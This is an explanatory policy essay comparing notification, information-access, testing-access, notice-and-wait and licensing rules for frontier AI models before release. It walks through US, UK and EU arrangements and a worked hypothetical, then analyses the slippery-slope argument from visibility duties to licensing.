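# Government visibility into frontier AI models before release, and whether it leads to licensing

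## What governments ask to see before an AI model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The same model can write software, summarize a contract or look for weaknesses in a computer network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the best-known ones. Since 2023, several governments have tried to learn about such models before their public release. Officials have asked companies to tell them that a model exists, to hand over documents about it, or to let government staff test it. None of this by itself makes release depend on permission, whereas under licensing a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. Critics of the milder arrangements warn that they lead to licensing, and defenders deny it.

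Because the frontier keeps moving, a law about frontier models needs a threshold that stays fixed long enough to enforce. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, covers models above 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A developer can calculate training compute before training ends, but it is only a rough indicator of what the model can do. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, added a cost test of more than $100 million. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, relies on tested capability instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order calls for a classified benchmarking process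 to decide, from a model's skill at cyber operations, whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer therefore cannot determine from its own records whether the order covers its model.

### From training to release

Developers train a model on a large body of text, code and images. Software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts this data well, and further rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

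Employees usually get a new model before the public does. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this stage internal deployment, when a system does useful work only inside the organization that built it. That work can be important. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Employees may also use a different version from the one customers later get. Companies often run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may connect them to private code and to the tools that launch new training runs. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

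Next, the developer may give selected outsiders a limited preview so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic gave a handful of partners access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar consortium called Daybreak.

General release takes two forms. Most American companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, so they can still change the model, restrict it or withdraw it. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A government that dislikes what it finds in a hosted model can ask the company to switch it off, but a developer that has published its weights can't switch off the copies other people have downloaded. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient safeguards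 for this "irreversible release" as a separate gap.

These stages make "before release" ambiguous. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar statute, define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a preview for outside customers already counts. Executive Order 14409 asks for a 30-day look before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which also falls before the preview. The agreements under which the US government tests models refer to the time before a model is publicly available, and public availability could come weeks after the preview. Internal use may have no starting date because, as Kwon and Casper point out, a company can move gradually from trying a model out to relying on it. SB 53 and RAISE both mention models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

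### What only the developer knows

By the time of release, a developer has months of records that few outsiders have seen. It knows how much compute and what data it used to train the model, how the model scored on dangerous tasks, how the model behaved without its safeguards, and what went wrong when employees used it. Some of this information is a trade secret, some is embarrassing, and much of it is hard to understand for people who didn't work on the model.

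Once a product is on the market, the public can learn about it without the company's help, from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use of an AI model produces no such information, so officials learn only what the company chooses to tell them. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where a company submits trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

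Giving officials the right to demand documents does not by itself solve this problem. Kwon and Casper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill that would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. Officials could send such a demand only to a company they already knew was covered, and they would have no reason to suspect that a company was covered if it used its powerful model only internally. New York's statute partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register, but registration identifies the company without revealing the models it runs internally.

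*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that officials ask for four kinds of information about models in internal use: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safety measures it has put in place, and who inside the company oversees all this. Existing law covers part of that list. SB 53 and RAISE both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither law requires developers to attach the underlying test data or provides for an independent check of the summary.

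### What a government could do with early knowledge

The most immediate use of advance information about a model is defensive. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, agencies that know this a month early can start patching their own networks and warn the operators of power grids and banks. Executive Order 14409 is meant to support this defensive work and also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry share information on AI-related vulnerabilities.

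Officials can also tell the developer what they find. Kanishka Narayan, then the UK's AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the aim was to find vulnerabilities and fix them before people use the systems widely. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through this kind of testing.

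Governments also have more routine uses for this information, which may matter as much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) names procurement as one reason transparency helps the state in particular, because a government buying AI systems needs information to do due diligence. Governments also have to decide what laws to write and judge how far ahead foreign competitors are. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) lists as one purpose of new testing agreements a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition.

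Finally, a government might try to delay the release, narrow it or stop it. Most of the argument is about this use.

Early knowledge of a model also has limits and risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by the CADE Project, cautions that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves afterward. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federal office holding sensitive details about unreleased models is an attractive target for thieves.

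### The bodies that do the looking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests frontier models and studies how to make them safer. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

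Of the three, only the EU AI Office is a regulator. AISI and CAISI have no legal power to make a company share a model. CAISI had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI's testers can see what a model can do without full safeguards. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most writing about it uses the older name.

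### Statutes, executive orders and voluntary agreements

How much a request from any of these bodies weighs depends on what stands behind it.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds companies whether or not they agree to it. It can carry penalties that courts enforce, and it lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. SB 53 and RAISE are statutes, and the EU's AI Act has the same force across the member states.

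An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can place duties on private companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so, usually because Congress granted it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used such a power, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make developers report on their largest training runs. The next president can cancel an order, and President Trump rescinded this one on January 20, 2025. His own order of June 2026 sets up a review that companies may decline. Officials finalized the framework for that review in August, but its details were hard for outsiders to judge because, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September, the White House had still not published it.

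A voluntary agreement is signed by a company and an agency, often as a memorandum of understanding. It typically carries no penalty, and either side can leave or ask for new terms. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the parties have since renegotiated them, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined. Agreements are quick to make and easy to adapt to a technology that changes every few months, but they are also easy to interrupt. In the autumn of 2026, AISI lost its early access to American models for 17 days after the White House asked the companies to hold them back, and Britain had no law it could use to require access.

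### Rules before harm and rules after it

Lawyers also distinguish rules that apply before harm occurs from rules that apply afterward. Before any harm, a developer may have to publish a safety plan, run tests or file a report. These requirements depend on predicting how new AI models will behave, which nobody does very well. After harm occurs, a victim can sue, a prosecutor can bring charges, or the company may have to explain an accident to the authorities. Such rules are easier to apply fairly because they deal with actual events, but they come too late for the people already harmed.

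Most AI statutes require reports both before release and after incidents. SB 53 requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new frontier model and an incident report within 15 days of a critical safety incident. RAISE allows 72 hours for the incident report. Both statutes shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A rule can apply before harm occurs without requiring developers to get permission. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish its report before deployment, but the developer does not have to wait for an official to approve the contents. The House of Commons committee also separates access to models from control over their release. Its list of ten gaps in British law has one entry for the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and another for the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.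 The committee wants Parliament to fill both gaps.

### The dispute

One side holds that officials can read a report or test a model while leaving the developer free to release it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, took this position in 2025. He wanted a place where someone could check whether a model was safe, and ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "we're not going to regulate it." People on this side may also say that a government is less likely to panic if it knows what is coming.

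The other side argues that if governments can examine models before release, they will soon decide what gets released. On this view, an official who sees a worrying test result will find it hard to say nothing, and companies that need the government's goodwill will be reluctant to ignore the official. This side gained an example in July 2026, when CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models. Developers had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the White House gives approvals for releases.

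Much of this disagreement can be tested against evidence. What does each duty require a developer to do, and what does it leave the developer free to do? Were critics right to call SB 1047 a licensing law? Why did American regulators of drugs, medical devices, chemicals and pesticides gain much stronger powers over new products, while other notification rules stayed as they were? Are the EU, the UK and the United States moving toward government approval of AI models, by law or in practice? If so, would that be worse than governments knowing nothing about a model until its release? What could a legislature write into a disclosure law to keep it from becoming a licensing law?

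## Notification, information access, testing access and licensing told apart

Writers on AI policy use "registration", "review", "vetting" and "approval" loosely. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, has a single indicator for "deployment approval, licensing or filing", so it groups submitting a form with obtaining a permit. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out that regulators in older industries do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing either, and that some systems called "registration" work as licensing.

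A rule's type depends on five things, whatever the statute calls it: what the developer must hand over, what happens if the government does not respond, who carries the burden of proof, on what grounds the government can stop a release, and what the penalty is for breaking the rule.

### The four duties

A notification duty requires a developer to tell the government that a model exists or will soon be released. The notice may contain little more than the names of the developer and the model, a date and a figure for training compute. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe, and the notice does not give the government grounds to block its release. The government can penalize the developer for failing to notify or for lying in the notice.

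That penalty can be heavy. Guha and colleagues give the example of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who agree to act for foreign principals to register with the Justice Department within ten days. A willful violation can bring five years in prison, yet the department does not choose who may be a foreign agent. Penalties can also go largely unenforced. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database or face daily fines that can reach thousands of dollars. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the sampled trials violated the reporting rules, and officials had still avoided punishing anyone.

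Information access is a government right to obtain documents, test results or explanations. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers might report. Under its scheme, a developer describes its current and upcoming training runs only to government officials, because the details are commercially sensitive. It shares test results, near misses and descriptions of its safeguards also with independent experts and other developers that report. Release does not depend on any of this. The paper leaves the timing open, so a developer might report a set number of days before release, after release, or when a model crosses some threshold of capability or risk. It also notes that a developer required to disclose the results of its safety tests may test less rigorously.

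Testing access lets officials run their own tests, so they can look for problems the developer never looked for and check what the developer has told them. Guha and colleagues warn that verifying some claims about AI systems requires an in-depth audit, which an agency may lack the authority or staff to conduct. Testing access can rest on an agreement, as at CAISI, or on a statute. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to launch standardized and sometimes classified tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under testing access alone, a bad result has no legal consequence. If a statute forbids release until an agency certifies that the model has passed, the test is part of a license.

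Under licensing, or pre-approval, releasing a model is unlawful until the government approves it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployment license that a developer gets, and keeps, by demonstrating compliance with specified safety standards. The paper compares this with the rules for selling medicines, and would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. Licensing can also apply at earlier stages, and Lawfare lists hardware, training and deployment as the possible points. Anderljung and colleagues see a case for licensing development as well, because models can be stolen before release and companies use them internally. Some proposals license the company instead of the model. Guha and colleagues cite a Senate bill from Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would require dominant platforms, including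 generative AI companies, to hold a license to operate. The dispute over pre-release visibility, however, is mostly about permission to release a particular model.

Two other rules lie between visibility and licensing. A notice-and-wait rule requires the developer to notify the government and wait a fixed time. The developer may then release the model unless the government has acted. A stop power lets the government halt, restrict or withdraw a particular model, but the government has to take the initiative.

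| Rule | What the developer hands over | If the government stays silent | Burden of proof | Grounds for stopping release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification duty | Basic facts about developer, model and date | Release is lawful at once | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | None | For a missing or false notice |
| Information access | Documents, test results, answers to questions | Release is lawful at once | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | None | For withholding or falsifying information |
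| Testing access | Use of the model, often for a set period | Release is lawful, at the latest when the period ends | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | None | For refusing access, if a statute requires it |
| Stop power | Nothing by itself | Release is lawful and stays lawful | Government | Those in the statute, such as imminent danger | For defying an order |
| Notice-and-wait rule | A notice, usually with documents | Release becomes lawful when the period ends | Usually the government | Those in the statute | For releasing early or defying an order |
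| Licensing | Whatever the application requires | Release stays unlawful | Usually the developer | Failure to satisfy the agency | For releasing without a license, however safe the model |

### If the government says nothing

Licensing reliably differs from the visibility duties in what happens when the agency doesn't respond. The other four answers can vary a good deal within each kind of rule. A developer may hand over its whole model under a testing agreement but submit only a short form and a fee for a license. A legislature could make an agency justify every refusal with evidence and still require developers to wait for the decision. It could also list very narrow grounds for refusal, or set a small fine for releasing without permission. Whichever of these it chooses, a license applicant can't sell its model if the agency never acts on the application, while a developer that only has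 to notify the agency can.

Guha and colleagues instead distinguish registration from licensing by the burden on the regulated company and the regulator's main purpose. They describe registration as close to checking a box so that officials can monitor an activity and respond when something goes wrong. Licensing involves significant review before the company may proceed, and typically serves to maintain minimum standards or to ration something. They concede that the distinction is often blurry. Their account fairly describes how the two kinds of rule usually feel to a company, but it misclassifies some cases. If an agency grants licenses the same afternoon, the burden is small, but developers still need its permission. Writing a thousand-page report is a great burden, but it is not a request for permission unless release depends on the report.

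An agency may well not respond to a developer, if only because it is short of staff. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers CAISI's budget too small to assess models systematically. If developers must notify such an agency of more models than it can examine, some will be released unexamined, at the public's risk. Under licensing, the same backlog keeps models off the market, which hurts developers and their customers.

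Updates make the problem worse, because developers change their models after release, often to repair faults. Guha and colleagues note that a licensing statute has to define when a change is large enough to need a new application. If the threshold is low, a repair to a dangerous fault has to wait for approval along with every other application. A notification duty also has to define an update, but a mistake in that definition only means the developer files an extra form.

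### Forms in between

A notice-and-wait rule gives the government control only if some agency has the power to intervene before the waiting period ends. Without that power, the rule imposes a delay, in which officials can patch their own systems or try to persuade the developer. The voluntary 30-day look in Executive Order 14409 is close to such a delay. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy BGR. The signed order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

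Under deemed approval, the developer must apply for permission, but the law treats the application as granted if the agency misses its deadline. Once that happens, the developer is as free as it would be under a notice-and-wait rule. If the agency does respond in time, it can usually refuse the application by finding only that the applicant has not made its case, whereas to intervene under a notice-and-wait rule it usually has to establish one of the grounds in the statute.

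Proposals for AI licensing do not always specify whether a developer may go ahead if the reviewer misses its deadline. Sexton wants a mandatory review of whether a model is safe to release, with no release for a model that fails. Decisions to block or release would be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. Sexton does not specify what happens after a missed deadline, so the scheme could be either ordinary licensing or deemed approval. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a different kind of automatic approval for companies that want to build applications on a licensed model. It would approve their applications if they closely resembled existing licenses and added no significant capability. Because this approval depends on resemblance rather than a deadline, an applicant with something new would still have to wait for an answer.

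Registration is a form of notification if the registrar must accept every complete filing, but it is licensing if the registrar may reject a complete filing because it objects to the product. Guha and colleagues give an example of licensing in pesticides, which the Environmental Protection Agency registers only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use.

A stop power can accompany any of these duties or stand alone. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill of July 2026, would combine one with visibility duties. According to Policy Gradients, a policy publication, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal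 use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". That description is right by the test of silence, because a developer that hears nothing from the secretary may release. Sexton criticizes the bill for the same feature, saying that it never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

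A company can limit a release at the government's request without any statute. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, around 20 companies according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, that the government had asked for the limit, and that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI released the models broadly 13 days after the limited release began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

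This arrangement is hard to classify because no published rule answers the last four questions. OpenAI called it a short-term step and objected to its becoming the default. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a news report from the day before the broad release that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A company that waits for such a signal is treating the lack of one as a refusal. One case cannot show that developers generally behave this way, but if they do, the result is de facto licensing, in which developers do not release without permission even though no law requires it.

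### A model ready on day 0

Suppose a developer finishes a hypothetical model, Heron, on day 0. That day it sends the government whatever the law requires, and it will release Heron as soon as it lawfully can. The developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model. The government has only the powers in the rule under discussion. For testing access, assume that the agency has 14 days to test the model and that the developer may release it after that, whatever the results.

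In one version of the story the agency never replies, and in the other it finds on day 20 that Heron can help a beginner attack a water system.

| Rule | Agency stays silent | Agency finds the hazard on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Notification duty | Release on day 0 | Heron has been on sale for 20 days. The agency can warn the developer or the public |
| Information access | Release on day 0 | The same, though the agency may understand the hazard better |
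| Testing access, 14 days | Release on day 14 | Heron has been on sale for 6 days. The agency can only warn |
| Notice-and-wait rule, 30 days | Release on day 30 | The agency has 10 days to make the required finding and block release |
| Licensing | No lawful release on day 30, day 300 or later | The agency refuses, or simply does not approve |

If the agency doesn't respond, a developer can release its model right after notifying the agency under a notification rule, and after 30 days under the 30-day rule, but under licensing it must wait indefinitely. Even a long waiting period is therefore a different kind of burden from licensing, because the developer knows when it will end and can sign contracts that start the next day.

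The hazard makes the visibility duties look weak, though how weak depends partly on the dates. With a 30-day testing window, the agency could have told the developer about the hazard ten days before release. A responsible company would probably have repaired Heron, but it would not have been legally required to. If the agency had held a stop power alongside the notification duty, it could have ordered Heron off the market on day 20, after customers had already had 20 days of access. If the developer had published the weights on day 0, that order would have come too late for the copies already downloaded.

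A notice-and-wait rule has a similar weakness once the waiting period ends. If the agency discovers the hazard on day 40, after the period has expired, Heron is lawfully on sale and the agency needs a separate power to stop sales. Licensing has the same problem if the agency approved Heron on day 25, unless the statute also lets the agency revoke the license.

The finding on day 20 could also be wrong because the test was faulty. Under notification, the developer can dispute the finding and keep selling the model. Under the 30-day rule, the agency would have to defend the finding, perhaps in court. Under licensing, the developer has to wait until it changes the agency's mind.

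### Three hard cases

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a registry for models above a threshold of size and capability. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not its weights. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would ask for evidence of registration.

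A ban on unregistered models looks like licensing, since a model needs an official entry before anyone may sell it. Whether it works as licensing depends on what the registrar may do with a complete filing. If the filing itself puts the model on the register, the developer controls the date of registration and the ban is only a strong penalty for not filing. Hadfield and colleagues seem to intend this, because they write that registration would not necessarily bring any other substantive requirements. But they also want inadequate or deceptive disclosures to lead, at a minimum, to de-registration, which under the ban would make it unlawful for any customer to use the model. Hadfield and colleagues do not explain who would judge a disclosure inadequate or whether the developer could first correct it. A registrar that could reject filings as inadequate before release, without clear limits,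 would hold something close to a licensing power.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-authored, develops the idea at greater length. It keeps the ban but excludes licensing requirements and mandatory standards. Developers would register a model before deployment and mostly report information they already have. Outside users of a frontier model would have to verify its registration, and a developer that failed to comply would pay a share of its annual turnover. The ban is therefore compatible with plain notification, provided that the registrar has no discretion.

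In the next case, a government test has no pass mark, but the agency announces the result in a press release. Legally this is testing access, because the developer may release Heron even on the day the agency announces that it is dangerous. The developer might still decide not to, since customers could cancel and insurers could raise their prices. Anderljung and colleagues list publicity among the tools of enforcement and cite financial supervisors in the United States and the EU, who publish the names of people they have punished for market abuse. Those people had broken a rule, however, whereas the AI agency would be publicizing its concerns about a model without finding that the developer had broken one.

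Bad publicity alone does not make the test a license, because a developer that holds Heron back after reading an alarming result may be responding to the facts, as it would if a university had published them. The distinction depends on how developers behave when the agency publishes nothing. If they release on schedule, the test is not a license, but if they wait for a reassuring press release because no customer will buy without one, the agency can block releases even though no law gave it that power.

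An agency that keeps asking for more data is the hardest case, because it may never refuse anything. Under a bare right of information access, the requests are a nuisance, but Heron stays on sale. Under a notice-and-wait rule, they can keep pushing back the release. Suppose the agency sends each request one day before the 30 days run out, and the developer needs 20 days to answer. If a request pauses the clock, *n* requests move the release to day 30 + 20*n*. If the clock restarts after each answer, they move it to day 30 + 49*n*, because each request adds 29 days of waiting and 20 days of answering. Five requests would move the release to day 130 if the clock pauses and day 275 if it restarts. Quick replies help much less if the clock restarts, because a developer that answered within a day would still lose 30 days per request.

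Such a rule still counts as notice-and-wait if it limits the agency's requests. If the agency can keep making requests indefinitely without finding anything wrong, the developer in practice needs its consent to release, and the rule works as licensing. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure requirements that are extraordinarily expensive to satisfy "effectively operate as a licensing scheme or ban", since few companies can afford to comply.

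### Separate duties or successive steps

Several proposals that distinguish these duties also put them in order. Anderljung and colleagues treat visibility and compliance as separate building blocks, and licensing as one of several ways to secure compliance. In 2023 they thought that governments could consider increasing visibility immediately, and that licensing might become warranted if models began to pose severe risks to public safety. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" if policymakers later want fuller licensing, but they allow that disclosure and auditing might be enough.

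*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out the sequence most explicitly, though for training runs rather than releases. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run. As models became more capable and the risks rose, regulators might require a risk assessment before the run, such as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might require approval for particular runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

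## The slippery-slope objection, premise by premise

A notice to the government puts little burden on a developer, and 14 days of testing is a short delay. Critics of visibility duties (notification, information access and testing access) often worry less about these burdens than about escalation, in which such a duty becomes a requirement to get approval. They fear that a legislature will write that requirement or that developers will start waiting for a yes without one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly raised this concern with President Trump in May 2026, and some critics of SB 1047 had called that bill a licensing law two years earlier.

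Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. A visibility duty raises the chance that the government will later require approval before release.
2. The record of other industries shows this.
3. Approval would be worse than no visibility.
4. No drafting can prevent the change.

Therefore governments should refuse visibility duties.

The direct evidence on premise 1 comes from AI policy, in the sections on SB 1047, on the EU and the UK, and on the United States in 2026. The sections on drugs; on devices, chemicals and pesticides; and on notification regimes that stayed that way bear on premise 2. The section on whether approval would be worse than no visibility covers premise 3, and the section on legal safeguards covers premise 4.

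Premise 2 is historical support for premise 1, so a critic who lost the argument about history could still defend premise 1 by pointing to the incentives of officials and voters. Critics include premise 4 because the obvious reply to the first three is to write a better law.

### Logical slopes and causal slopes

Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* summarizes terms that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer introduced in his 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*. The "instant case" is the decision under consideration, and the "danger case" is the later decision that the speaker fears. Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument concedes that the instant case is acceptable in itself but claims that it makes the danger case more likely. A critic who says that government testing would leak trade secrets is therefore objecting to testing itself rather than making a slippery-slope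 argument.

Schauer also treated arguments from added authority as a separate kind. A court that approves six-person juries also claims the power to decide how large juries should be, and someone might object to that claim without objecting to six jurors. Mayo doubts the distinction, since people usually object to an authority because of what it may do next. Both descriptions fit the AI debate. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, conclude that opponents of a voluntary review of new models objected less to coercion than to the government having any settled role.

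The logical version of the objection holds that there is no principled place to stop between looking at a model and licensing it. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), show how such reasoning can go wrong even when each step looks sound, because it assumes that if each case resembles the next, the first must resemble the last. They place cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for some action and 0 the clearest case against it, and call two cases similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. An official acts in a case at 0.95, follows that precedent at 0.90, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.10, where almost everyone would agree that acting is wrong.

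A waiting period could grow in this way, because nobody can say why 21 days is acceptable if 28 is not, or 28 if 35 is not. But a waiting period of any of these lengths differs in principle from a license, because it ends even if the agency never answers. The logical version of the objection therefore fails as a general claim about visibility and licensing. It keeps some force for rules that contain a number, such as a count of days or a compute threshold.

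Rizzo and Whitman explain why such numbers are hard to defend. Their example is a rule against executing people with an IQ of 70 or below. The line is clear, but its defenders have no good answer for why a single point should decide whether someone is executed. A line with a better rationale is usually vaguer, or harder to apply because it depends on something nobody can measure. Lawmakers face the same choice when they regulate AI by a compute threshold or by tested capability. Tested capability leaves officials more room to move the boundary.

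The causal version of the objection, which is the one worth testing, accepts that a clear line exists but predicts that later decision-makers won't keep to it. Rizzo and Whitman discuss the natural reply that a future government can decline to approve a further step if doing so would be a mistake. They answer that the future government may consist of different people. The legislators who vote for a notification duty may firmly oppose licensing, but a different majority may hold power when licensing comes up. The two versions can also combine, since, as *Living on a Slippery Slope* points out, a logical slippery-slope argument may move people or institutions even after someone has shown that it is flawed.

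### What could carry a government from looking to licensing

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) asks how one decision can lead to another. His main example is whether gun registration leads to confiscation. He argues that several different processes could produce that result, some without changing anyone's opinion of confiscation.

The simplest mechanism is that the first step makes the next one cheaper. Once guns are registered, for example, the police know which houses to search. Volokh also gives invented numbers for a vote on street cameras, which apply to AI almost unchanged. Suppose 20% of voters want no government testing of models, 20% want testing but oppose licensing, and 60% want licensing but would settle for testing. Suppose also that 30% of those who favor testing or licensing will vote against anything that requires an expensive new government laboratory.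 A licensing bill then fails with 42% of the vote (70% of 60%), while a testing bill passes with 56% (70% of 80%). Once the laboratory exists, nobody objects to its price, so licensing passes with 60%, and the voters who wanted only testing have helped to bring it about.

The example assumes that a majority already wanted licensing and that only the price of a laboratory prevented it, which is doubtful for AI. The main drawback of licensing is delay for developers and their customers, and a laboratory reduces that delay only if it makes reviews quick. Knowledge probably makes licensing easier than a laboratory does, because an agency that has read two years of test reports can write a licensing standard that it could not have written before. Volokh draws the uncomfortable conclusion that people who oppose a policy may have reason to keep the government from learning how to carry it out well.

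A compromise can also be unstable because some voters like it least. Volokh imagines people who would prefer legal marijuana but think an unenforced ban is worse than a strict one, because it teaches contempt for the law. Once a mild ban exists and users ignore it, these people vote for harsh enforcement. Testing without any power to act invites the same reaction. In the Heron example, an agency with only testing access could do no more than warn people about the hazard it found. A voter who never wanted the government to test models might find that absurd and support licensing to fix it. This seems a more serious danger than the price of a laboratory, though a stop power would answer that complaint without requiring every developer to get permission.

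Laws can change attitudes too. People without time to study a subject may reasonably treat a law's existence as some evidence that the reasons behind it are good. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where the subject is complicated, few people hold firm views, and the public trusts the institutions that made the law. AI is complicated, but it is less clear whether the public trusts those institutions.

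Much then depends on which reason people remember. People could take red-light cameras to mean that the police may record drivers breaking traffic laws, or that the police may record anything done in public. Pre-release testing also has a narrow and a broad justification. The narrow one is that agencies need a few weeks to repair their own networks, which supports a short period of early access. The broad one is that no powerful model should reach the public until the government has looked at it, which comes close to an argument for licensing. A legislature may adopt a testing law for the narrow reason, and ten years later everybody may cite the broad one.

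Framing may also make licensing seem more acceptable. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the subjects chose a mid-priced camera over a cheap one, but 72% chose it when the experimenters added an expensive third model. Similarly, if testing were already the law and some politicians wanted to ban new frontier models, licensing would look like the moderate option. And if no disaster follows the start of government testing, supporters will tend to credit the tests, even if there would have been no disaster without them.

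However, people can change their minds for good reasons. Government tests might reveal that models are more dangerous than people thought, and voters might want licensing as a result. Volokh accepts that some people will see learning where others see desensitization. A critic who objects to licensing that comes about this way has to show that the voters are wrong, which falls under premise 3.

Small changes may get through because nobody thinks they are worth fighting. Voters have little time for politics, reporters prefer large stories, and politicians don't like to look petty. Officials could gradually tighten many parts of a visibility law, such as the length of the review period, the list of required documents, and the definition of an update. But small changes get through most easily when opponents aren't paying attention, and frontier developers can pay lawyers to read every draft.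 The review period in Executive Order 14409 got shorter between the May draft and the signed order. Smaller companies and the people who use the models are more likely to miss small changes.

The first step can also create new political power. Volokh observes that an enforcement agency's staff tend to press for a broader law, out of both conviction and self-interest. Contractors who run tests for the government would have similar reasons. CAISI is small by Washington standards, so this effect is probably weak in the United States for now.

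A law can also reduce the number of people who oppose a stricter one. In another of Volokh's hypothetical cases, half the public owns guns. A handgun ban is opposed by 80% of owners and 25% of everyone else, or 52.5% of the public. If a burdensome training requirement slowly reduces ownership to 40%, opposition falls to 47%, although neither group has changed its views. A reporting duty could similarly reduce opposition to licensing if it were expensive enough to drive small developers out of frontier AI, leaving mostly large companies that can afford to apply for licenses. A one-page notice costs too little to have that effect.

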